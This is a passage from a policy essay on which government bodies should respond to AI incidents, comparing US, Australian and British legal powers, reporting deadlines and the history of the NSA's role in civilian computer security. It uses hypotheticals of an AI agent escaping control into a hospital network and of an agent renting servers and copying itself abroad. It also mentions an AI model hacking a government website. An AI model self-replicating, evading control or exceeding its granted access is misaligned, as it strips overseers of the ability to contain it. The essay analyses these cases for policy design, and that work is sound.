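The objection to secrecy is the best documented, though it concerns model testing rather than incident response. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the benchmark for deciding which models the order covers will be classified, and that the NSA's director has the final say on each model. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role, and Hickok says the criteria and results cannot be obtained through freedom of information requests. A company that thinks the NSA misjudged its model would struggle to prove it. If the same terms governed incident response, the public might never learn whether the agency had warned the other hospitals in time.

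Defenders of the arrangement have a decent answer. Hickok herself accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, and an attacker could learn as much from a published account of a live response. Legislators and judges with clearance can still supervise secret work. Civil bodies aren't always open either, as the halt to CAISI's public reports shows. Hickok contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and invite comments, but nobody could hold a public consultation in the middle of an intrusion. The objection is therefore weak during an incident and much stronger a month later, when there is time to explain what happened and most of the reasons for secrecy have gone.

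Another objection is that a security agency can have conflicting missions. The NSA, for example, defends networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If an AI agent entered a hospital's network through a previously unknown flaw, the NSA would learn of a new way into thousands of other networks from the incident report. It would then be tempted to delay warning others so that it could use the flaw itself. AI makes this conflict worse because a capable agent may find many such flaws in one run and record them all in its logs.

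Supporters of using security agencies reply that a government that both protects systems and exploits their flaws must decide whether to disclose a flaw no matter who receives the report, and that the people who understand the flaw best should advise on that decision. I still expect it to matter who hears first. If a hospital reports a flaw to a civil body, that body can warn other hospitals before anyone proposes keeping the flaw secret.

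 By contrast, if the NSA hears first, someone has to persuade it to speak.

Agencies could also use incident data for surveillance or prosecution. The agent's logs may contain users' conversations and patients' records, and the NSA could search them for foreign targets and the FBI for crimes. Hickok complains that EO 14409 leaves out privacy and civil liberties, including the implications of giving the NSA access to AI systems. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled hacking, so a company whose own agent broke into a hospital might worry that prosecutors would read its incident report.

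Few people want a government to ignore evidence of a serious crime, though, and CISA could pass the same logs to the FBI. Limits on what any agency may do with the data therefore matter more than which agency receives it. The recipient still matters somewhat, because an intelligence agency has many more uses for the data than a civil cyber agency, and outsiders are less likely to notice if an intelligence agency breaks the limits.

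These fears could lead companies to report less. A developer with customers in Europe may not want them to learn that it sends incident logs to an American spy agency. Hickok expects that very few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems, and they might not trust it with their citizens' data either. But an engineer might be franker with the NSA than with the EU AI Office, because the NSA can't fine a company and is good at keeping secrets. The effect probably depends on the company and on how much choice the law leaves it about reporting. A legal duty to report would reduce the problem, though a company could comply and still volunteer very little.

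The last objection is that a security agency can put pressure on companies that refuse its demands, as the Defense Department did when it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk." A company that had seen this might hand over more in an incident than the law requires. But the Brennan Center describes a similar case involving a civil department. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order came before the testing process in EO 14409 could have started. Some people asked whether the company's dispute with the Pentagon had played a part, and the administration's allies denied that it had.

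The most general reply to all these objections is that civil bodies can be captured or politicised too. The Brennan Center reports that the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. It also cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had already left his White House post, helped hold up EO 14409 until the administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A civil regulator may not protect the public any better than the NSA would if it depends on the companies for expertise, or if its director's job depends on the president.

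Elected officials direct security agencies too. The NSA's director, for example, answers to the defence secretary and the president. This is only limited reassurance, because the Brennan Center also describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025. Civilian control requires review by people who don't take orders from the president, as well as political direction, and secrecy makes that review harder. A civil regulator can behave just as badly as an intelligence agency, but a company can usually take it to court and a journalist can usually read its decisions.

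### Whom the public trusts

Surveys offer limited help because they mostly cover regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of them thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The other options were "too much" and "about the right amount".

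People can want more regulation without trusting the government to do it well. The Pew Research Center surveyed American adults from 17 to 23 February about their confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively". Its report, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to do this. Confidence may therefore depend partly on who is in the White House, which would make it a poor basis for choosing a permanent institution.

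YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) bears more directly on the choice between agencies. It surveyed 1,063 adult citizens from 9 to 11 February about government bodies, without reference to AI. Net trust, the share who trust an agency minus the share who distrust it, was plus 2 for the Defense Department, zero for the NSA, minus 2 for the FBI, minus 4 for the Department of Homeland Security (which contains CISA) and minus 10 for the CIA. These gaps are too small to support much of a ranking, but they don't suggest that Americans would prefer Homeland Security to the NSA for the job.

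In an older YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% opposed it, while 82% said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. None of these questions covered who should respond when an AI agent is out of control in a hospital. Someone could want a strong regulator and still prefer that the NSA handle such an incident.

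### An illustration: when an interim role pays

A simple formula can combine the benefits of a security agency's role with the risk that it becomes permanent. The numbers here are invented, and the unit of harm is arbitrary. An interim role pays if

B × n > p × L + K

where B is the harm the agency averts per incident, n is the number of incidents before handover, p is the chance that the role outlasts its need, L is the cost if it does, and K is the damage to civil capacity. Rearranging gives the highest p at which the role still breaks even: (B × n − K) / L.

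With B = 10, n = 3, L = 40 and K = 5, the benefit is 30. Subtracting 5 and dividing by 40 gives 0.625. On these numbers the government should accept the role if it thinks the chance of permanence is below 62.5%, which is a surprisingly generous limit. It doesn't survive small changes to the assumptions:

| Case | B | n | L | K | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | 3 | 40 | 5 | 0.625 |
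| Only one incident before handover | 10 | 1 | 40 | 5 | 0.125 |
| Permanence costs twice as much | 10 | 3 | 80 | 5 | 0.313 |
| More damage to civil capacity | 10 | 3 | 40 | 20 | 0.25 |
| A civil lead with borrowed analysts would avert 8 of the 10 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 5 | 0.025 |

The bottom row matters most. B has to be the extra harm averted by putting the agency in charge, compared with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing. If CISA could do most of the job with a few NSA analysts, almost any risk that the agency's role becomes permanent is too high.

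Damage to civil capacity makes a late handover more likely, so a rise in K should also raise p. And n must include only incidents before the planned handover date. Otherwise, the longer an agency keeps the role past that date, the better the arrangement looks, because every extra incident it handles counts as a benefit.

Nobody has measured B, p, L or K for AI incidents. Earlier interim roles might give a rough idea of p, and officials could estimate n by counting recent incidents, if they agreed on what to count. L is the hardest to estimate because it requires measuring a lasting loss of privacy or political accountability in the same unit as a weekend of disruption at a hospital.

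## What the law already lets security agencies do in an AI incident

To take over the hospital case on Monday, the NSA would need legal permission to help the hospital. If the developer or another company refused to cooperate, someone would also need the power to order it to act. Permission to help is easy to find in American, British and Australian law, but the power to order a company to act is much rarer, and lawmakers mostly wrote it with intruders, wars or natural disasters in mind.

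### The United States: plenty of help, few orders

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually known as PPD-41, is the basic American document on who responds to a cyber incident. It divides the federal response into three concurrent lines of work. The FBI leads threat response, the Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. Government Technology reported that officials compared a cyber incident to an arson, with the asset responders as the firefighters.

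The NSA leads none of the three. According to the directive, the FBI leads threat response because a significant incident will often raise at least the possibility that a foreign state is involved. Its drafters had therefore considered hostile states and still chose a police body that works through the courts.

An AI agent that has escaped control would fall within PPD-41, because the directive defines a cyber incident as any event on a network that puts computers or information in jeopardy, whether or not there is an attacker. If the incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public health, the agencies can form a joint coordination group. The directive settles which agencies lead, but it doesn't change their legal authority or give them any power over companies. It also tells responders that they should generally let the victim decide whether to notify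 other companies and the public, so a hospital embarrassed by an incident could delay a warning to other hospitals.

PPD-41 still appears to be in force. It has no expiry date, and in June 2026 Horizon described the FBI and CISA in much the same roles. But a president can replace a directive without publishing the new one, and parts of this one are out of date. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) put the White House's Cybersecurity Coordinator "or an equivalent successor" in charge of the group that coordinates policy during an incident. The White House abolished that post in 2018, and its reorganisation of cyber policy in November 2026 may have changed these arrangements further.

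The civil part of the arrangement also rests on a statute, so it is harder to change quietly. Under a 2021 law, the homeland security secretary can declare a significant incident, after which CISA coordinates asset response and can draw on a special fund. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the secretary renews it.

Executive Order 12333, which has governed American intelligence agencies since 1981, allows the NSA and other agencies to lend equipment, technical knowledge and expert staff to other federal departments. The lending agency's general counsel has to approve expert help case by case. With that approval, CISA could already lawfully borrow NSA analysts to help the hospital. The order also restricts what the agencies may collect and keep about "United States persons", a term that covers most American companies as well as citizens.

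The other rule, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The NSA is part of the defence department. Reading a hospital's logs at the hospital's request isn't law enforcement in any ordinary sense, but seizing servers from a company that objects might well be. So the NSA is in a much better legal position to help a civil responder than to coerce anyone.

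No federal statute clearly allows an official to order a developer to switch off or isolate a dangerous model. EO 14409 doesn't provide that authority either, because its testing scheme is voluntary. In an emergency, officials would have to rely on a power that Congress created for another purpose, and each option has a problem.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and put them first when national defence requires it. That could help the government get server capacity or engineers quickly, but using the act to make a company stop work would be harder to justify. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign property, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It would suit a case in which a foreign state was running a stolen model, but not an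 accident in California. A section of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communications facilities, but only in a war or under threat of one. Export controls can block foreigners' access to a model, as the Commerce Department showed with Anthropic in June 2026, but they don't stop the model from running.

The most promising route is for a security agency to get a court's permission to contain the incident. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of American computers that ran Microsoft's email server software, without asking the owners first. But the FBI needed a suspected crime to get the warrant, and the main computer damage offences depend on what somebody knew or intended. If an AI agent enters a network without anyone having told it to, the FBI might struggle to identify a crime.

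### Australia: intervention as a last resort

Australia has gone further than the United States or Britain. The *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, in the version in force since June 2026, allows the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's counterpart to the NSA, to enter a private company's computers and fix the problem itself.

The power sits at the top of a ladder. To get onto the ladder at all, the home affairs minister has to be satisfied of four things:

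1. An incident has happened, is happening or is imminent.
2. It has affected, or is likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset, such as a major hospital or electricity network.
3. There is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
4. No existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

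If the incident is part of a declared national emergency, the minister can skip the third test.

The minister can then authorise the secretary, the department's top official, to demand information from the companies involved. At the next level, the minister can authorise the secretary to order a named company to do or stop doing something, but only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself and the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Disobeying the order is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

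The Australian Signals Directorate can intervene only if an order to the company would not work. The minister has to decide personally, and the prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. They can agree by telephone, as long as they make a written record within 48 hours. Normally the company first gets a draft of the decision and 24 hours to comment, but the minister can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of intervening.

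Once authorised, ASD can analyse the company's systems; copy, alter or delete data and programs; and disconnect computers from the network and take them away. Its staff can enter business premises, and police can help them by using reasonable force against property but not people. ASD cannot use the power to attack whoever caused the incident or to intercept communications. The authorisation lasts at most 20 days.

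The approvals are strict, but the time limit is weaker than it looks because the minister can issue a fresh authorisation in the same terms as soon as the old one runs out. There is no limit on the number of renewals, though the minister must take into account how many there have already been. By Ackerman's standard this is a poor design, because the tenth renewal needs no more support than the first.

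The supervision afterwards is better. The inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies receives a copy of each authorisation within 48 hours. ASD has three months to report to ministers on what it did and how well it worked, and the secretary has to report to Parliament's intelligence committee. ASD has to return any computers it took and remove any equipment it connected. This part of the Act doesn't require ASD to delete data it copied, so the data it holds could grow even if its powers are time-limited.

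The Australian arrangement is permanent, and under it a civil department calls on ASD temporarily for a specified task while staying in charge throughout. ASD's role is not really an interim one, since it isn't standing in for a civil body that will take over later. The arrangement is close to what critics of the NSA's role would prefer, which is a civil lead that borrows help from a security agency.

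The civil side of the power has already grown once. In the 2021 text in the Federal Register of Legislation, this part of the Act was headed "Responding to serious cyber security incidents". An amending Act in the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) included a schedule on managing the consequences of incidents, and the heading now covers all "serious incidents". The secretary can therefore demand information and give orders after a flood, but ASD can still use the power only for a cyber security incident.

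That restriction could cause trouble in an AI incident. The Act defines a cyber security incident by unauthorised access to computers or interference with them, and access is unauthorised if the "person" who causes it isn't entitled to it. Nobody has to be able to identify that person, but the definition seems to require one. A government lawyer could argue that the developer caused the access by running the AI agent, and might well win, but settling the question while the agent was moving through a hospital's network could delay the response.

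The Act also has gaps in coverage. Assets outside Australia generally don't count as critical infrastructure. Assets the federal government owns don't count either, unless a minister has declared them or the rules list them. The exclusion for government assets may have mattered in 2026, because the health statistics website that an OpenAI model hacked belonged to the government.

Slay's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) found that the Act did not explicitly address AI risks, and that most respondents thought it was unequipped for emerging threats. Many wanted it to cover AI services and the largest cloud companies. Slay also recommended examining powers to intervene earlier. At present the minister can give directions before an incident, but needs an adverse security assessment of the company, must try to negotiate in good faith and normally gives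 28 days' notice. The Department of Home Affairs (2026) consulted until 1 May on changing those directions. Its second consultation, *Consultation on proposed amendments to streamline and modernise*, followed in July with wider proposals.

### Britain: advice or emergency rule

Britain's main cyber responder, the NCSC, is already part of a security agency, GCHQ. GCHQ's founding statute lets it advise and assist organisations on protecting their information. The NCSC can therefore help the hospital for as long as the hospital wants, without a minister's approval. It can't make anyone accept help, because it isn't a regulator and has no power to fine or give orders.

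This weakness is partly deliberate, since it encourages companies to speak openly. In 2023 the NCSC agreed with the data protection regulator not to pass on a victim's information without the victim's consent. But if a company refuses to say more, the NCSC can ask again but cannot compel it to answer.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, GCHQ can obtain a warrant to interfere with computers. A secretary of state issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner approves it. It normally lasts six months, and in an emergency the commissioner can review it within three working days after the minister signs. The warrant is for obtaining communications or other information, so it could help GCHQ find copies of an AI agent, but it does not give GCHQ a general power to shut them down.

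The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also allows the government to make emergency regulations in an emergency, if the need is urgent and existing law is too slow or too weak. An emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to health services, energy supplies, money and communications.

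If these conditions hold, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Ministers could order a developer to stop a model, close a data centre or confiscate its machines, and they could name GCHQ to carry this out. The government therefore has very broad powers to intervene in an AI crisis, but only once the crisis is already very serious. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience slightly overstates the problem when it complains that the government lacks such powers.

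Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and even with approval they last 30 days at most. Ministers can then make new regulations, but Parliament has to vote again. This is a stronger check than in Australia, where a minister can renew his or her own authorisation.

The British government did not use these powers even for Covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Act. Since powers this drastic can go unused even in a disaster they seem designed for, it would be a mistake to count on them in an incident involving an AI agent in a few data centres.

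As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers give directions to companies under cyber regulation when a compromise of their systems threatens national security. It would also bring large data centres under that regulation, but not AI developers as such.

### Who has to be told, and when

Developers' legal duties to report AI incidents run to civil bodies. Since those bodies can't act on what they don't know, the deadlines matter as much as the powers. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

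| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police |
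| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Essential services and cloud companies | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | National cyber authority or response team |
| UK's 2018 network security regulations | Essential services and cloud companies | 72 hours | The regulator for the sector |
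| Australia's critical infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | 12 hours for a significant impact, otherwise 72 | ASD |
| US cyber reporting Act of 2022 | Critical infrastructure companies | 72 hours, subject to CISA's final rule | CISA |

The first three rows cover AI developers, and the rest cover victims or the companies whose computers are involved. Only the Australian route leads directly to an intelligence agency. Developers are likely to know first what their agent is doing, yet they get some of the longest deadlines. In California, a developer who reports on the last permitted day could do so after most of the first response is over.

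The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. It gives a developer two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. A model copying its own weights out of the company counts as a breach, so the code was written with this kind of case in mind.

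The AI Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. It also leaves national security to the member states. If an AI agent built only for a French defence agency escaped, its developer would have no duty under the Act to tell the AI Office. The Office also couldn't stop a member state from making its own intelligence service the first responder, and it has no authority to direct that service.

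California's SB 53 requires developers to report only four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer may not have to report an agent that has escaped but neither hurt nor deceived anyone. The state's emergency services office can pass reports to the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to contain anything.

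### An agent on rented servers

Suppose a Californian company sells an AI agent. An engineer finds that the agent has used a business account to rent servers, copied itself onto them and begun taking small online jobs to pay for more servers. Copies are now running under several names in Virginia, Frankfurt, London and Sydney. Nobody has been hurt, and every bill has been paid.

Responders first have to establish what the agent copied. If the copies are only programs that send requests to the developer's model, the developer can stop them all by refusing the requests. If the copies include the model's weights, they can run without the developer, and someone has to shut down each server they run on.

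Closing an account at a server company may not require any legal power. The company can usually do it under its own terms, and most companies would do so within hours if the AI developer gave them a list of accounts. Legal compulsion matters if a company refuses, perhaps because the customer has paid and the only evidence against the customer is a phone call from a stranger. It also matters if the developer keeps quiet to protect its reputation.

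In Virginia, CISA can give advice and warn other companies, and the NSA can lend it analysts. The FBI can investigate, but the agent rented and paid for its server rather than breaking into one. The FBI would have a much easier case to put to a judge if the agent had paid with a stolen card. No federal body has a clear power to order either the developer or the server company to act. The military has no clearer authority over the copies abroad. In 2018 Congress authorised US Cyber Command to act on foreign networks to disrupt campaigns of cyber attacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, but this agent belongs to none of them.

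In Frankfurt, the developer has five days to notify the AI Office that the weights have left the company, if it signed the code. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. But a recall can't remove a copy from a server that the developer doesn't control. The EU's NIS2 directive may be a better tool, because it lets national cyber authorities give the larger cloud companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. However, the directive defines an incident as a compromise of data or services, and it isn't clear that a paying customer has compromised either.

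In the UK, the NCSC can urge the company running the servers to act, and GCHQ might get a warrant to look for other copies of the AI. The government cannot make emergency regulations until the incident threatens serious damage.

In Sydney, the government's powers depend on whether the agent is likely to affect critical infrastructure. The rented servers probably don't count as critical infrastructure themselves, because a data centre counts only if it mainly serves governments or other critical infrastructure operators with important data, and knows that it does. But if one copy starts probing a major hospital's network and the risk to the country is serious enough, the minister can authorise orders covering the hospital and other assets in the affected sectors, including ordinary data centres. If a data centre won't or can't comply, ASD can go in and delete the copies.

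So the answer to whether anybody can order a shutdown depends on how far the incident has gone:

| Place | While the copies only spread | Once they seriously threaten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear power | Still no clear power to order it; the FBI can seek a warrant if it suspects a crime |
| EU | Doubtful, under NIS2 | Probably, through a national cyber authority |
| United Kingdom | No clear power | Ministers, if the damage is grave enough for emergency regulations |
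| Australia | No clear power | Home Affairs, with ASD as a last resort |

An AI agent that copies itself is easiest to contain on the first day, when there may be four servers to find and no evidence of damage to show a minister. By the time the damage is bad enough for the British or Australian powers to apply, there could be four thousand servers. Handing the case to a security agency wouldn't fix this, because the NSA and GCHQ have no more authority than CISA to give orders to a server company. In the United States, the FBI is the security agency with the best chance of forcing a shutdown, and it would need a judge's approval.

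Ortega's proposal would help with the reporting half of the problem. Before releasing a system, a developer would write down its argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The self-copying agent would qualify on Tuesday if its developer had claimed, as it surely should have, that the agent could not spread this way. The developer would then have 24 hours to report it, even if nobody had been injured.

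A power to order containment on the same terms is harder to draft. Someone would have to order a paying customer's servers shut down on one engineer's word, and the engineer would sometimes be wrong. Australia's requirement that an order be proportionate and technically feasible would work just as well at this early stage, but its requirement of serious prejudice to the nation would not. A legislature could replace that second requirement with a shorter time limit, such as 48 hours, and let a judge decide on any extension.

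## How earlier interim security roles ended

Governments have given security bodies civil jobs before, and some of those jobs later passed to civil bodies. Few of these arrangements were strictly interim, with a successor named at the start. More often, a government turned to soldiers or spies for their skills, and somebody else later had to take the job away from them. The cases are therefore better evidence about how handovers happen than about whether officials keep a promise to make one.

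The closest parallel to AI incident response is the protection of American civilian computers, which the NSA and civil departments have contested since 1984.

### The NSA takes on civilian computers

According to Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), a blog post that draws on Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, the directive originated when President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film about hacking, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether it could really happen. An NSA official gave a different account in an internal memo, writing that the NSA had "engineered" the directive. The memo is quoted in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a critical history by a privacy group.

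Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984. Until then, the NSA had protected classified information, while the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), part of the Commerce Department, set standards for other government computers. The directive made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the security of both. His remit now included unclassified information whose loss could harm national security. He could review and approve all security standards, and the NBS could publish only those computer security standards that a cabinet-level steering group had approved. He still needed a department head's permission to inspect that department's facilities. The directive had no end date and didn't name a civil body to take over later.

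The government could cite a real shortage of civil capacity. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civil agencies in 1985 and found all of them vulnerable. Only five had minimal safeguards, and only two offered formal training, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). Defence officials told the committee that the NSA had the experience to fix this. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step but criticized it for not dividing responsibilities between the Defense Department and the civil agencies.

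A year after the directive, the health department's inspector general told Congress that he had not seen it and had no say in it. Dan Glickman, the congressman who led the opposition, pointed out that a document labelled a national security directive could avoid the public notice that an ordinary regulation needs. An official who had worked on the directive replied that the drafters had invited every agency to their meetings.

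The role grew in October 1986, when John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a second directive that defined "sensitive" information much more broadly, to include economic, financial, agricultural and many other kinds. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the NBS, said that it left out "no data that anyone would spend money on". EPIC describes this directive as extending the NSA's authority to computers outside government. The House committee reported only a concern that it could reach the government's private contractors.

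Businesses now joined the civil libertarians in objecting. Mead Data Central, which sold access to news and legal databases, feared restrictions on information anybody could read in print. BankAmerica complained that the NSA was refusing to recertify the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used to protect money transfers. In March 1987, Poindexter's successor withdrew the second directive, which had lasted less than five months, as part of negotiations with Congress over a bill addressing the first.

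That bill became the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. It made the NBS, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for the security standards of unclassified federal systems. NIST had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged them suitable. The NSA's director had objected that the bill would create two programmes doing the same work.

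The NSA's formal authority over civilian computers lasted a little over three years, and Congress ended it before the civil body was ready to take over. Kammer supported the bill but admitted that the NSA had technical skills his agency lacked and was unlikely to acquire. The Act did not transfer the people who had those skills.

The White House took longer to change its own rules. In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a directive replacing the one from 1984. The National Security Council (1992) released only part of the new directive. NIST (1991) told federal agencies that the Act and the new directive together had clarified who did what.

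### Whether NIST's authority held

In March 1989, about fourteen months after the Act became law, NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how to carry it out. Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, signed for NIST and told the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) that the agreement provided a structure for discussing conflicts between national security and ordinary civilian data.

GAO thought that NIST had given too much away. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, took Congress through the procedure for a planned security technique:

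1. A working group of six, three from each agency, reviews the technique before the public sees it.
2. If the agencies can't agree within 60 days, either can take the matter to the secretaries of defence and commerce.
3. The dispute can then go through the National Security Council to the president.
4. NIST can do nothing on the matter until somebody resolves it.

The Act let the president overrule a standard, but he had to do so personally and tell Congress promptly. The memorandum made it possible to stop a standard before it existed, with no notice to Congress. NIST replied that the procedure covered only new research projects. Socolar pointed out that, even on that reading, the NSA could hold up a project that NIST wanted. The memorandum also required NIST to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without checking them.

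NIST's early record as the responsible body was also unimpressive. The Act required agencies to write security plans by January 1989, but GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) found that 50 of the 85 agencies it surveyed had submitted all of theirs. GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) concluded that the planning process had limited impact.

Cryptographic standards are the best test of NIST's independence, because the NSA has an interest in breaking codes as well as making them. The results over the next quarter-century were mixed. In January 1988 the standards bureau renewed the Data Encryption Standard despite the NSA's reluctance. In 1991 NIST proposed a digital signature standard built on an NSA design, and in 1993 the White House announced the Clipper Chip, an NSA-designed encryption device for which the government would hold the keys. EPIC traces both to the working group set up by the 1989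 memorandum. Companies and the public largely refused to use the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

NIST handled the Data Encryption Standard's successor much better. From 1997 it ran an open international competition in which cryptographers around the world published attacks on one another's designs. Two Belgians designed the winner, which NIST adopted in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard. The NSA gave advice, but anyone could see the designs and argue about the choice.

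The worst failure came in 2006, eighteen years after the Act, when NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of its four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the method's constants could hold a secret key that let them predict its output. NIST kept the method in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard of this kind. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and later removed it. An outside review in 2014 recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary.

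NIST used the same legal authority well in 2001, when hundreds of outside experts could check the work, and badly in 2006, when it relied on the NSA for a method that few others were examining. An incident response body would struggle to arrange that kind of outside checking, because it can't hold an open competition to analyse a hospital's logs over a weekend.

### From a secret directive to CISA

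NIST wrote standards, while the job of watching networks and responding to intrusions went to the Department of Homeland Security after Congress created the department in 2002. The White House's *Cybersecurity Policy* (2008), a directive President George W. Bush signed that January, confirmed that Homeland Security would lead the defence of federal civilian systems, with the Defense Department in support. It also created a National Cybersecurity Center to coordinate the agencies. The center's director could require them to consult one another but couldn't make them agree, and his appointment needed the defence secretary's concurrence.

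The directive was top secret, so outsiders could hardly check whether practice matched it. *White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program* (Aftergood, 2010) recalled the Senate Armed Services Committee's complaint that "virtually everything" about the initiative was highly classified. The NSA released the text only in June 2014, after EPIC had pursued it for five years. According to *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy* (Aftergood, 2014), most of it had been unclassified all along.

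It did not work that way in practice. Rod Beckstrom, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who became the center's first director, resigned in March 2009 after about a year. Scientific American's *Federal cyber security revolving door continues as Hathaway departs* reported that his letter said the center had received five weeks of funding in 2008 because of obstacles inside the department and elsewhere. "NSA currently dominates most national cyber-efforts," he wrote, as quoted by eWeek, and he called this a bad strategy. One of his reasons, according to Hunton's *Director of United States National Cybersecurity Center Resigns, Citing Obstacles*, was that intelligence work has a very different culture from running and securing networks. EPIC's *Cybersecurity Czar Steps Down, Warns of Growing NSA Influence* (2009) noted that the new Director of National Intelligence had just told Congress that the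 NSA should be responsible for network security.

Beckstrom was defending his own office, but five weeks of funding in a year is hard to dismiss. It also fits the worry that a civil body will lack funding while a security agency does the work meant for it, although some of the obstacles here were inside the civil department.

The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense reached a truce in September 2010. Under their *Memorandum of Agreement* (2010), Homeland Security sent a senior official, staff, lawyers and privacy officials to work at the NSA, and the NSA and Cyber Command put teams in Homeland Security's operations centre. Each side's staff stayed under their own managers, and neither department gained legal powers over the other. This arrangement is a useful model for lending analysts to a civilian agency that is leading a response. Either department could leave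 at 30 days' notice, but the agreement had no end date and no target for when Homeland Security could manage without the help.

Later agreements had the same weakness. The DoD Inspector General, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, lists further memoranda in 2015 and 2018. The 2018 memorandum followed preparations for the military to help defend that year's elections against attacks, according to Defense One's *Pentagon, DHS Spell Out How They’ll Cooperate on Cyber Defense* (2018). Auditors later found no plan with milestones and deadlines, and the officials in charge said they had never meant the memorandum to work like a contract, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of the Memorandums* (2021).

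Statutes did more to settle which agency was in charge. In 2014 Congress made the homeland security secretary responsible for carrying out information security policy across civil agencies, and that provision is still in the U.S. Code. Two years later a presidential directive, PPD-41, gave the department the lead in helping victims. In November 2018 Congress made one of the department's directorates its own agency, CISA.

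The NSA's role in civilian computer security lasted three years if it ended when Congress took away the legal authority, or thirty-four if it ended when a civil agency was in place to do the operational work. The NSA never left the field entirely. In 2022, its director gained the power to issue binding directives on national security systems, a power SC Magazine compared to CISA's over civil agencies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* of June 2026, the director still holds the title of National Manager that Reagan created, though only for those systems.

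### The army hands over atomic energy

Atomic energy passed to civilian control much faster and more completely after the Second World War. The US Army had run the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, since 1942. When Japan surrendered, the army controlled the laboratories, the factories, the uranium and most of the relevant knowledge, and no civilian body existed to take them over.

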